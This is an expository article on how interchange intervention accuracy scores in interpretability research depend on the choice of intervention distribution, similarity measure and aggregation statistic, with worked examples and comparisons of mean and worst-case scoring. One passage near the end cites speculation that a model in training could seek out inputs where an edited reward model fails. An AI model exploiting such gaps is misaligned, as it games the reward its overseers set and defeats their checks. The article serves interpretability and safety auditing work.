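# How the Choice of Interventions and the Way Errors Are Combined Shape Interchange Scores

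## Interchange interventions and the three choices behind a score

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a score between 0 and 1 for how well a proposed algorithm describes the inner workings of a trained neural network. Researchers use it in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms networks learn in training. To compute it, an experimenter runs the network on one input and overwrites part of its internal state with the state it had on another input. IIA is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

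Interchange scores are based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a coarse causal description of a system is a faithful simplification of a detailed one. Scientists have applied the theory to weather patterns, batteries and epidemics. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned it into an experimental method for language models, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the formula for the score. According to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a readable algorithm that accurately describes a network can support guarantees about how the network will behave, and the lack of one is a reason to question whether the network is safe.

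An interchange score depends on the network and on three choices researchers make: which inputs to pair, which part of the network's state to overwrite, and how to combine many results into one number.

### Causal models and alignments

A causal model consists of variables and rules that set each variable's value from the values of others. Unlike a table of correlations, it also predicts what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* entry counts these effects among a causal model's basic predictions.

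Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) define interventions formally in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. The values of exogenous variables come from outside the model. Every other variable is endogenous and has a structural equation, a function that returns its value given the values of the other variables. In a model without loops, the exogenous values determine all the others. An intervention, written X ← x, replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged.

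The arithmetic example in the first of the 2021 papers shows this in a simple case. An algorithm adds three digits x, y and z by first computing an intermediate sum, S₁ = x + y, and then returning S₁ + z. On the input (1, 2, 3), S₁ is 3 and the output is 6. If we intervene and set S₁ to 9, the output becomes 12, because the last step still adds z = 3.

A neural network fits the same definition. Its variables are its activations, the numbers its units take on while processing an input, and its trained weights supply the equations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that, unlike with weather or economies, an experimenter can read and set every activation exactly. Interventions on a network are therefore almost always feasible, but they may not be meaningful. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern attach to each model a set of allowed interventions, partly because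 some interventions on the detailed system correspond to nothing in the coarse one, and partly because some make no sense even in the coarse one. Their example of the latter is changing the temperature of an ideal gas while holding its pressure and volume constant.

Testing an algorithm against a network therefore involves two causal models. The high-level model is the proposed algorithm, with a few named variables. The low-level model is the network, with thousands or millions of unnamed variables. An alignment specifies which part of the network is supposed to carry each high-level variable. For the adding network, an alignment might assign S₁ to a group of units in an early layer and z to another group. It must also specify how to translate the numbers found in those units into values of the high-level variables. This translation is usually obvious for inputs and outputs (the network's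 answer is whichever option has the highest score), but the experimenter has to discover it for everything in between.

Most of a network's variables normally fall outside the alignment. An explanation that leaves out these unmapped variables implies that they do not matter for the behaviour in question.

### The swap and the accuracy formula

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The model runs on the base input while part of its internal state is replaced with values from its run on the source input. The experimenter does this to both the algorithm and the network. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the adding algorithm's intermediate sum becomes 4 + 5 = 9, and the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the experimenter copies the activations at the aligned site from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), then runs the remaining layers.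 If the site carries x + y, the network should also output 12. An output of 6 would mean that the replacement made no difference, and 15 would suggest that the site carried the whole sum.

Terminology varies between groups. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses "activation patching" for any overwriting of activations, including setting them to zero or adding noise. "Interchange intervention" covers only replacements that come from a run on another input. The advantage of interchange interventions is that each component takes only values it would have on some real input.

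If the two models agree for every base and every source under an alignment, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network with respect to these swaps. One disagreement refutes the claim of exact abstraction, but it need not refute the algorithm, because the alignment may be at fault. Geiger, Wu and colleagues made this point in 2023 with a tiny network that computes the AND of two bits without error. Its algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for each bit. With (false, true) as base and (true, true) as source, swapping the variable for the first bit leaves the algorithm holding true and true, so it returns true. The corresponding swap on the network's first hidden unit gives an output of about −0.26, which counts as false.

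The mismatch arises because the weights rotate the two bits by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit holds a mixture of both. If the experimenter undoes the rotation and swaps the first rotated coordinate, the network's output matches the algorithm's on every swap. An experimenter who tested only single units would have rejected a correct algorithm.

Exact agreement is rare in large networks, which is why there is an accuracy. The original formula, in slightly simplified notation, is

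$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|X|^{2}}\sum_{b\in X}\sum_{s\in X}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,H^{V\leftarrow s}(b)=\kappa\big(L^{\Pi(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\big)\Big]$$

Here X is the set of inputs, b is a base input and s is a source input. H^{V←s}(b) is the high-level model's output on b when variable V is set to the value it takes on s. L^{Π(V)←s}(b) is the network's output on b when Π(V), the site that the alignment assigns to V, is set to the value it takes on s, and κ converts the network's raw output into an answer. The bracket preceded by **1** equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The formula is an unweighted average over all ordered pairs of inputs, including those in which an input is its own source.

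The 2021 paper that introduced the formula applies it to another two-bit AND network. With true written as 1 and false as 0, the two hidden units compute h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the network answers true when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. It gets all four inputs right. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of the two intermediate variables, which gives 32 swaps, and the network and the algorithm agree on 26 of them, an IIA of 81.25 per cent. All six failures are among the eight swaps after which the algorithm predicts true. In those eight, h₁ + h₂ is 1.05 twice, exactly 1.00 four times and 0.95 twice, and only 1.05 exceeds the threshold. The network therefore succeeds on only one in four of the swaps that should produce true, and its score is above 80 per cent because it agrees with the algorithm on all 24 swaps that should produce false. A single further training step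 on the swaps themselves raised the score to 100 per cent without changing the network's answers on ordinary inputs.

Averaging over all pairs is feasible for two bits but quickly becomes impractical for larger tasks. The 2025 paper works through a task with four slots and three possible shapes per slot, which gives 81 inputs, 6,561 ordered pairs of base and source, and 531,441 combinations when two variables take their values from two different sources. With English prompts, there are too many pairs to enumerate, so experimenters draw a sample. The later definition of IIA in the 2025 paper therefore replaces the sum over all pairs with an expected value over a probability distribution P, which it leaves unspecified.

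The 2021 paper treats an IIA of 1 over every pair as proof of the abstraction relation, whereas Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, hold that even a perfect IIA does not certify causal abstraction in general. They differ mostly because they have different kinds of algorithm in mind. The 2021 proof concerns an algorithm reduced to inputs, one intermediate variable and an output, so the output is the only thing downstream of the swap to check. An algorithm with a chain of intermediate variables also predicts what the later variables should become after a swap in an earlier one, and IIA does not test those predictions because it compares only outputs.

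### Similarity, distribution, statistic

The 2025 paper puts IIA inside a wider family. Its Definition 41, of an approximate transformation, measures how closely a high-level model H matches a low-level model L with a single number:

$$\mathop{S}_{I\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_I)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(I)})\big)\Big]$$

Applying a sampled intervention I to the network gives the model L_I. Solving that model means running the computation and recording the value of every variable. The map τ translates these values into values of the high-level variables. The map ω translates I into an intervention on the algorithm, and solving the resulting model, H_ω(I), gives the values of the algorithm's variables. Sim compares the two sets of high-level values, and S combines the comparisons from many sampled interventions into one score. If the score passes a cutoff η, the high-level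 model counts as an η-approximate abstraction of the network.

The maps τ and ω come from the alignment. Even with the alignment fixed, an analyst is free to choose three things:

- a similarity function, Sim, which decides what counts as agreement in one test and how much a near miss costs;
- a probability distribution, P, over the interventions to test;
- a statistic, S, that turns many results into one.

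P is the intervention distribution, and applying S is what people usually call aggregation.

The same paper gives an example with two adding machines. The detailed model adds whole numbers, and the coarse one adds only multiples of ten. Sim is the absolute difference between their sums, P spreads its weight evenly over the numbers to add, and S is the mean. The two models differ by 10 whenever the last digits carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits, so the result is 4.5. For the same two machines, using the maximum instead of the mean, as in the approximate abstraction of Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, gives 10. Keeping the mean but replacing the absolute difference with a check for equality gives 55 per cent agreement.

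The name "IIA" fixes two of the three choices, the similarity function and the statistic. Sim equals 1 if the two models give the same output and 0 otherwise, whatever the other variables do, and the statistic is the expected value. The name doesn't fix the distribution, which readers have to find in the experimental details. In the original formula, the distribution is uniform over all ordered pairs of inputs. In the 2025 version, it is whatever the experimenter declares or, quite often, whatever the dataset happens to contain. Geiger and colleagues describe Sim as a kind of distance, on which 0 is perfect, but for IIA it measures agreement, on which 1 is perfect.

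Other settings give measures that go by other names. If P puts all its weight on swaps where base and source are the same input, nothing changes inside the network, and IIA collapses into ordinary accuracy at matching the algorithm's outputs. LIME, a popular method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it, scores its explanations with a mean over a small neighbourhood of inputs and no internal interventions. Méloux and colleagues survey measures from outside the neural-network literature. Zennaro and colleagues compare probability distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and take the worst case, whereas Zhu and colleagues, like Kekić and colleagues, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence and take the mean. (Both divergences are ways of saying how far apart two probability distributions are.)

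The distribution is the easiest choice to overlook because it combines several draws. Each interchange intervention requires a variable to swap, a source that supplies its value, and a base that receives it.

The choice of variable can change the score a lot. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues' algorithm assigns roles to particular attention heads, the components that move information between word positions. Swapping the variable assigned to the heads that write out the name gives the unmodified model an IIA of 0.995. Swapping the variable assigned to the heads that suppress the repeated name, "John", gives 0.645. Each score uses the same network, algorithm and formula, and 200 prompt pairs for each of three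 random seeds. Drawing the two variables equally often would have given 0.82 and hidden this difference.

The choice of source matters in a similar way. Mueller and colleagues write that the counterfactual input, their term for the source, "defines the task to a large extent". With the same sentences about Mary and John, suppose the source replaces a name with a random one. The experiment then tests how the network prefers the right name to a random one, which differs from how it produces the right name in the first place. Mueller and colleagues add that the metric also defines the task. They use one fixed set of counterfactual inputs per task for every method, so that scores on the benchmark are comparable.

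Geiger and colleagues prefer instead to leave the three choices open. They argue that the correct measure of faithfulness depends on the situation. For safety reasons, some inputs may call for a perfectly faithful explanation, while an approximate one will do for others. The two positions are compatible, since a benchmark has to standardise something and a safety audit focuses on particular inputs. But if the right measure depends on the use, a reader cannot tell from an IIA reported without its distribution whether the explanation is good enough for any particular use, a drawback that defenders of the flexible view say little about.

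### A worked example on three bits

A small calculation shows how far the choices can move a score. The task has three inputs, o₁, o₂ and o₃, each either true or false, and the right answer is

$$o_5=(o_1 \wedge o_2)\vee o_3$$

where ∧ means AND and ∨ means OR. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a copy of GPT-2 on this task and got an IIA of about 0.78 for o₅ at a site where they later located o₃. The network in the calculation is an idealised one that makes no mistakes, so every count is exact.

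Suppose a researcher proposes that a site in the network carries the final answer, o₅, but the site carries only o₃, and the network computes o₁ ∧ o₂ elsewhere and combines the two afterwards. Under the researcher's hypothesis, a swap at the site should make the network output the source's o₅. The network instead outputs (o₁ ∧ o₂ of the base) ∨ (o₃ of the source).

With fair bits there are eight equally likely inputs. For this purpose they fall into four groups.

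| o₁ ∧ o₂ | o₃ | o₅ | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 1 |
| true | false | true | 1 |
| false | true | true | 3 |
| false | false | false | 3 |

With the base (true, true, false) and the source (false, false, false), the hypothesis predicts false because the source's answer is false. The network still has o₁ ∧ o₂ true from the base, so it outputs true and the hypothesis fails. If o₃ were true in the source, the prediction and the output would both be true whatever the base was. The hypothesis therefore fails only when o₃ is false in the source and o₁ ∧ o₂ differs between source and base.

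Four of the eight inputs have o₃ false. In one of them, o₁ ∧ o₂ is true, and this input fails as a source with the six bases where o₁ ∧ o₂ is false. In the other three, o₁ ∧ o₂ is false, and each fails as a source with the two bases where o₁ ∧ o₂ is true. There are therefore 6 + 3 × 2 = 12 failures among the 8 × 8 = 64 ordered pairs. The other 52 pairs agree, so the IIA is 52/64, or 0.81.

The same 64 pairs give different scores if the distribution or the statistic changes. A pair is changed if the algorithm predicts that the swap will alter the output, and unchanged otherwise. Since o₅ is true on five inputs and false on three, 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 pairs are changed and 34 are unchanged. Nine of the twelve failures are on changed pairs.

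| Pairs in the test | Number | Agreements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordered pairs | 64 | 52 | 0.81 |
| Changed pairs | 30 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Unchanged pairs | 34 | 31 | 0.91 |
| o₁ ∧ o₂ false in base and source | 36 | 36 | 1.00 |
| o₁ ∧ o₂ true in base and source | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| o₁ ∧ o₂ true in one, false in the other | 24 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Each input with itself | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |

The eight pairs of an input with itself always agree, since such a swap does nothing. The original formula includes them, and dropping them lowers the score to 44/56, or 0.79. The worst-case error over the 64 pairs is the maximum possible. On some pairs the hypothesis predicts false and the network outputs true, and the similarity function has only two values, match and mismatch.

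An exact test would have rejected the hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues explain, in their account of how to build an alignment, that a site carries a high-level variable only if each state of the site translates into one value of that variable. Here the site is in the same state, "o₃ is false", on the inputs (true, true, false) and (false, false, false), yet o₅ is true on one and false on the other. No such translation exists, so the abstraction fails before any averaging.

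The average, meanwhile, can be made to look much better without touching the network. Let q be the share of inputs on which o₁ ∧ o₂ is true. Keep o₃ fair and independent of the other two bits, and draw base and source independently. The source has o₃ false with probability ½, and base and source differ in o₁ ∧ o₂ with probability 2q(1 − q). A swap fails when both happen, so

$$\mathrm{IIA}(q)=1-\tfrac12\cdot 2q(1-q)=1-q(1-q)$$

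With fair bits, q is ¼ and the formula gives 0.8125, which matches the count. With q = 0.05 it gives 0.9525, and this only requires a dataset in which o₁ and o₂ are each true about 22 per cent of the time. Many readers would take 0.95 as strong support for the claim that the site carries the finished answer. The formula never falls below 0.75, its value at q = ½, so no dataset of this kind gives the false hypothesis a very low score.

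Scoring only changed pairs is of limited help, because the rare inputs are also rare among the changed pairs. By the same reasoning as before, the agreement on changed pairs is 1 − 3q/(2(1 + q)), which is 0.70 for fair bits but about 0.93 for q = 0.05.

The true hypothesis, that the site carries o₃, predicts (o₁ ∧ o₂ of the base) ∨ (o₃ of the source), which is what the network computes. It therefore scores 1.0 on all 64 pairs and on every subset of them, for any value of q, and its worst-case error is zero. When o₁ ∧ o₂ is false, o₅ equals o₃, so both hypotheses predict the source's o₃ on all 36 pairs of such inputs. Only the twelve pairs on which the o₅ hypothesis fails can distinguish the two, however many of the other pairs are tested. When q is 0.05, those twelve make up 4.75 per cent of random draws, so a test of 200 pairs would contain nine or ten of them on average.

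## Averaging agreement over a representative sample of pairs

Most published interchange scores are means. Researchers who report a mean want to know how often the algorithm would predict the network correctly on inputs like those it normally handles, and they treat the pairs they test as a sample of such cases. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the rotation of a layer's activations that best lines up with the high-level variables. Their paper extends the IIA formula to k variables swapped at once, each with its own source:

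$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|X|^{k+1}}\sum_{b,s_1,\dots,s_k\in X}\mathbf{1}\Big[H^{V_1\leftarrow s_1,\dots,V_k\leftarrow s_k}(b)=\kappa\big(L^{\Pi(V_1)\leftarrow s_1,\dots,\Pi(V_k)\leftarrow s_k}(b)\big)\Big]$$

When k = 1, this is the original formula. If the score is α, Geiger and colleagues call the algorithm an α-on-average approximate abstraction of the network. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) keeps the mean but, like the 2025 definition, does not specify the weights.

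### The case for a mean

An experimenter can estimate mean agreement from a sample of pairs. If a share p of all pairs agree, the standard error of an estimate from n independent pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). This error does not depend on the number of possible pairs, so a few hundred draws give a usable confidence interval whether the task has 6,561 pairs or an unlimited number. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), on how a language model picks the largest of several numbers, reports IIA as a mean over 400 held-out cases. If those cases are independent, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points. A sample gives no similar bound on a maximum over all pairs, since a single untested pair could raise it.

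A mean also penalises a failure in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose a network checks whether a price lies between two limits, but gets the answer wrong when the price is within a cent of one of them. The algorithm still describes the network's behaviour on nearly all prices, and its mean score stays close to 1. A worst-case score that counts each pair only as a match or a mismatch would give this network the same score as one that ignores the limits.

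Mean scores are also useful for ranking methods. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, (w = x) = (y = z), and it learned the task perfectly. They then tested whether the network computes the two equalities separately and compares them. The best alignment found by DAS had an IIA of 1.00. The best from a brute-force search over groups of neurons had 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation had 0.73. Under an all-or-nothing test, both alternatives would have failed without being ranked.

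Means are also easy to optimise. Muratore and Mathis describe their training objective as a differentiable relaxation of IIA. It replaces the yes-or-no test of whether two answers match with a measure of how far apart they are, and keeps the average over sampled pairs.

### What the samples contain

The way researchers draw their samples changes what the mean estimates.

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues grounded interchange interventions in the theory of causal abstraction and applied them to BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were full of quantifiers and negations, and BERT answered 88 per cent of the examples correctly. The team sampled 1,000 of the examples it got right and ran all 1,000,000 ordered pairs for each variable and location. However, their maps of success rates count only the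 pairs they called impactful, on which the swap changes the algorithm's output. These are the changed pairs of the three-bit example.

The study scored only changed pairs, those in which the swap should change the answer, to isolate the swap's causal effect. The rule serves that purpose, because a location with no influence on the answer scores zero on changed pairs but would get credit for every unchanged pair in a plain average. However, the rule does not test whether a swap that should do nothing does nothing. In a yes-or-no task, a swap that flipped the answer every time would score 100 per cent on changed pairs and fail on every unchanged one. Separate scores for the two kinds of pair would expose this. The study's other measure, the largest set of examples on which every swap succeeds, did include unchanged pairs, as long as the set contained at least one changed pair.

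Two years later, the DAS paper defined IIA as a uniform average but did not sample inputs uniformly. In the equality task, Geiger and colleagues balanced their datasets across the two labels. If they had instead drawn the four objects independently from a stock of 100, w would equal x only one time in a hundred. Both pairs would be unequal on 98 per cent of inputs, so the right answer would nearly always be "true", and a network that always answered "true" would do very well. Balancing removes that problem, but the mean is no longer an average over objects drawn at random.

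In the same paper's language experiment, the experimenters replaced a word in a sentence only with a term more general or more specific than its counterpart. They left out unrelated words such as "car" and "tree" because the right label would have been ambiguous. For both tasks, the main tables report the best of three training runs, with scores averaged over the pairs used to train the alignment rather than the test pairs the researchers had set aside.

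Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, restricted the inputs. They asked Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to say yes only if a price fell between two limits. They drew prices uniformly between $0.00 and $9.99, but kept the gap between the limits between $2.50 and $7.50, because Alpaca made errors outside that range and they wanted behaviour they could explain. Their mean agreement is therefore an estimate for a version of the task that Alpaca does fairly well.

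Recent papers also differ in how they form pairs. For training, Muratore and Mathis match each prompt with another from a comparable group by a random derangement, a shuffle that leaves nothing in its original place. This prevents a prompt from being its own source, which would make the pair agree automatically.

### Keeping only correct answers

The most common restriction in recent work is to keep only inputs that the network answers correctly. The rationale is that the algorithm usually describes how to do the task correctly. On inputs the network gets wrong, the network and the algorithm already disagree before any swap, so a mismatch after the swap is weak evidence about the variable under test. Similarly, Wu and colleagues expect only partial support for even the right hypothesis when the algorithm solves the task perfectly and the network does not.

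Wu and colleagues also measured the effect of filtering out inputs the model answered wrongly. Alpaca was right on 85 per cent of prompts. For the hypothesis that it checks the lower and upper limits separately, the highest IIA at any location was 0.86 on all inputs, 0.88 on inputs it answered correctly and 0.71 on 1,000 inputs it got wrong. Across locations, the scores on the wrong inputs had a correlation of 0.84 with the original scores. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca seems to use the same mechanism when it fails. If so, the filter discards inputs on which the explanation still partly holds.

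A formula from a neighbouring field gives the size of the effect. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, study tests in which an experimenter edits a step of a model's written reasoning and checks whether the final answer changes accordingly. Some such tests keep only problems that the model originally got right. Let C be 1 if an item passes the filter and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the item shows the predicted response. The filtered score then exceeds the unfiltered one by

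$$\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}=P(C=0)\,\Big(P(A=1\mid C=1)-P(A=1\mid C=0)\Big)$$

The first expression is theirs, and the second follows from it because A and C take only the values 0 and 1. The gap is the share of items dropped multiplied by the difference in score between kept and dropped items. Pan and Pan measured a gap of 7.4 percentage points for the model GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic problems, and the gap was positive for all four systems they tested.

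The identity does not depend on any assumptions about reasoning or mechanisms, so it also applies to IIA. For Alpaca, it gives 0.15 × (0.88 − 0.71), or about 0.026, close to the reported difference of 0.02. The match is approximate because each reported score is a maximum over locations.

Filtering out prompts that a model answers incorrectly matters more when the model is less accurate. Both prompts in a pair have to pass, so the share of possible pairs that remain is the square of the accuracy. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They concluded that it adds six and eight in ordinary base-ten arithmetic and then converts 14 to February. For each task, they drew 4,096 random pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly and held out 512 pairs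 for testing.

| Task | Prompts | Accuracy | Ordered pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 65.3% | 43% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 71.4% | 51% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 70.8% | 50% |
| Addition | 10,000 | 97.2% | 94% |

Filtering out the prompts that Llama got wrong skews the sample. Llama got every month question right when the answer fell within the same year, but only 55 per cent of those that ran past December. Questions that stay within the year make up 66 of the 288 month prompts (23 per cent), but 35 per cent of those that pass the filter. The filtered mean therefore gives extra weight to questions that never need the final conversion from 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues tested the excluded prompts separately. When they moved the internal state from month questions that Llama got wrong into plain addition problems, Llama gave the correct sum in 63 per cent of the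 swaps.

The weekday task also shows the limits of a held-out test. Only 70 of the 98 weekday prompts pass the filter, and these form 4,900 ordered pairs. Because 3,584 pairs are used for training, nearly every prompt in the test pairs also appears in the training pairs. The weekday scores, all above 98 per cent, therefore show that the alignment works for new combinations of prompts seen in training, but they are weaker evidence about prompts outside the 70.

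Applying the filter to each model separately also makes models harder to compare. The intervention analysis in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, uses only pairs on which the model correctly tells a safe input from an unsafe one, so two models' scores can come from different sets of pairs. The study's other analyses use the same 57 text pairs and 60 image pairs for every model, including the misclassified ones.

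Pan and Pan recommend scoring every item when the predicted response is known for all of them, and stating the filter otherwise. In interchange interventions, the algorithm gives a prediction for every pair, so researchers can always report scores both with and without the filter. Muratore and Mathis instead take the expected answer from the network's own behaviour on the source prompt, so a wrong answer no longer counts against the explanation. On natural science questions, an alignment trained this way tracked the model's own answers, including wrong ones, better than one trained on the correct answers.

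### Errors on each pair and differences between averages

IIA compares the network with the algorithm on each pair, then averages the results. The alternative is to average each model's outputs first and then compare the two averages. Causal scrubbing, a related test that swaps only values the explanation treats as interchangeable, takes this approach by comparing the network's average result with and without the swaps.

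The second method is more lenient because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the adding algorithm predicts 12 on one pair and 8 on another, and the network returns 15 and 5. Both averages are 10, so the difference between them is zero. The errors on the individual pairs are 3 and 3, and their mean is 3. In general, if h is the algorithm's output and n the network's,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[n]-\mathbb{E}[h]\,\big|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,|n-h|\,\big]$$

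and the two sides are equal only if the errors never point in opposite directions. With yes-or-no answers the contrast can be total. If the algorithm predicts "yes" on half of the pairs and the network says "yes" on exactly the other half, the averages are identical and the IIA is zero.

The same issue arises in the theory, where an exact transformation, one of the standard definitions of abstraction, requires the two models to have the same distribution of outcomes under every allowed intervention. If the detailed model returns a fair coin flip and the coarse model returns the opposite of that flip, their distributions match although they disagree every time. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, report that Beckers and Halpern recognized in 2019 that an unfortunate choice of distributions can hide a mismatch in mechanism. In their own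 approximate version, both models receive the same random input and the distance is computed before averaging, so the coin example would get the largest possible error.

Comparing averages still makes sense for explaining an aggregate, such as how much of a network's overall performance remains after the swaps. But it is poor evidence that the network follows the algorithm on particular inputs, which is what IIA is supposed to measure.

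### Objections and replies

Critics of the mean object that it can hide a concentrated failure. An IIA of 0.95 might reflect scattered errors, or the explanation might fail completely on one kind of input that makes up a twentieth of the sample. Defenders can reply that, if the sample is representative, a failure that affects one case in twenty should lower the score by a twentieth. They can also report the mean by group or the inputs on which the explanation holds.

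Wu and colleagues instead repeated the average on altered inputs. When they added irrelevant text before the instruction, the best score fell from 0.86 to 0.83. An alignment trained with one pair of price limits scored 0.94 on that pair and 0.95 on another. These checks address the worry that the original sample was too narrow, but they cover only the changes that someone thought to try, and the average would still hide a subgroup that nobody suspected.

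Another objection is that the chance level depends on which pairs are used. Wu and colleagues estimated it by replacing the learned rotation with a random one, which gave scores of about 0.50 for the two hypotheses they accepted and about 0.60 for the two they rejected. They attribute the difference to how often the swap changes the label.

In the three-bit example, a swap with no effect leaves the base answer in place, so it agrees with the algorithm on exactly the pairs where the algorithm's output is also unchanged. Under the hypothesis that the site carries o₅, 34 of the 64 pairs are unchanged, so an inert site would score 0.53. Under the hypothesis that it carries o₃, the output changes only if o₁ ∧ o₂ is false in the base and o₃ differs between base and source, which is true of 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The other 40 are unchanged, so an inert site would score 0.63 on the same network and the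 same 64 pairs.

Learning the alignment can raise the baseline score further. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that were at chance on the equality task. Small networks stayed near 0.50, but the score rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Wu and colleagues tried the same with an untrained network of Alpaca's size. It scored as high as 0.69 at some locations, about the same as a dummy model that always gives the most common answer (0.66). The scores of those alignments dropped to zero on altered inputs and on a second untrained network. Without these controls, the mean score would not have revealed the problem.

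A related complaint is that an intermediate score such as 0.8 is hard to interpret. It means that four out of five swaps from the chosen distribution gave matching outputs, not that four fifths of the algorithm is right. The shortfall could come from a wrong algorithm, a poor alignment or the network's own mistakes. Wu and colleagues hold that an IIA of 100 per cent identifies a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one, while a low score does not prove that none exists.

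They answer the complaint by reading the score against a floor, set by the random rotation, and a ceiling, set by the network's accuracy on the task. At one location, the hypothesis with two limit checks scored 0.83 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.85, so it covered 94 per cent of the distance between them. A rival hypothesis, that Alpaca works out the midpoint between the limits, had a best score of 0.70 and a floor of about 0.60, so it covered roughly 40 per cent. The two hypotheses look much closer on their raw scores.

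The ceiling is less reliable than the floor. The hypothesis that Alpaca checks only the lower limit reached an IIA of 0.90, which is above the model's accuracy. On the inputs Alpaca got wrong, the ceiling would be zero, but the IIA was 0.71. These problems don't affect the ranking of two methods that search for an alignment to the same algorithm on the same pairs, because both methods have the same floor and ceiling. Comparisons between algorithms are affected, because each algorithm has its own set of unchanged pairs and therefore its own floor.

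## Taking the largest error over all interventions

An explanation can support a guarantee only if it holds under every intervention the guarantee covers, and a high mean does not establish that. In the three-bit example, the false claim that the site carries o₅ reached a mean agreement of 0.95 on a suitably chosen dataset, even though some kinds of swap failed every time.

Rare failures matter more when something is looking for them. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a reward model, which scores another model's behaviour during training. If engineers use an explanation to edit the reward model, the model in training may find the inputs on which the edit fails. The paper describes this as speculation, but concludes that any guarantee has to rest on behaviour across all inputs.

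### From a maximum to an expectation

The distance that Beckers and colleagues proposed in 2019 starts from the worst case. In the notation of Definition 41, it is

$$d_\tau(L,H)=\min_{\tau_U}\ \max_{I,\,u}\ d\Big(\tau\big(L_I(u)\big),\ H_{\omega(I)}\big(\tau_U(u)\big)\Big)$$

Here u is a context, a setting of the exogenous variables, which for a network is an input. L_I(u) is the detailed model's state in that context after the intervention I. As before, τ and ω translate states and interventions into high-level ones, and d measures the distance between the two resulting states. The map τ_U matches contexts across the two models, and the minimum selects the most favourable match. If the largest distance is at most α, the coarse model is an α-approximate abstraction. α can be zero only if the abstraction is exact.

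Their next version adds a probability for each context. It replaces the maximum over contexts with an expected value but keeps the maximum over interventions:

$$\max_{I}\ \sum_u \Pr(u)\; d\Big(\tau\big(L_I(u)\big),\ H_{\omega(I)}\big(\tau_U(u)\big)\Big)$$

A variant is useful when small errors are acceptable but large ones are not. For each intervention, it computes the probability that the distance is at least some threshold β, and the score is the highest of these probabilities. Suppose one model is off by 1 in every context, and another is off by 100 in one context out of a hundred and exact in the rest. Both have an expected error of 1, but with β = 50 the first scores 0 and the second scores 0.01.

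Beckers and colleagues then relax the maximum over interventions as well, because researchers often adopt an abstraction precisely so that they can ignore unusual situations at the detailed level. The ideal gas law, for instance, may be meant only for gases in equilibrium. Their other example is setting a room to 70°F. One way of doing so is to superheat one corner and freeze the rest until the average comes out right, but nobody who sets a thermostat has that in mind. A heater with a fan will most likely warm the room fairly evenly, and this knowledge supplies a probability for each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention. They call it an intervention distribution, a narrower use of the term than the usual one for interchange tests. If J is an intervention on the coarse model, the distance becomes

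$$\max_{J}\ \sum_u \Pr(u)\sum_{I}\Pr(I\mid J)\; d\Big(\tau\big(L_I(u)\big),\ H_{J}\big(\tau_U(u)\big)\Big)$$

A maximum remains, but only over the coarse interventions.

The three-bit example shows how much each step loses. Here the base is the context and the source is the detailed intervention, so the coarse intervention sets o₅ to true or false. Strictly, the theory requires each state of the site to translate into one value of o₅, which is impossible here. Labelling each swap by its source avoids the problem. The error is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, and q is again the share of inputs on which o₁ ∧ o₂ is true.

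| How the errors are combined | q = 0.25 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over sources and bases | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum over sources, mean over bases | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Maximum over the two values of o₅, mean over sources and bases | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Mean over everything | 0.19 | 0.05 |

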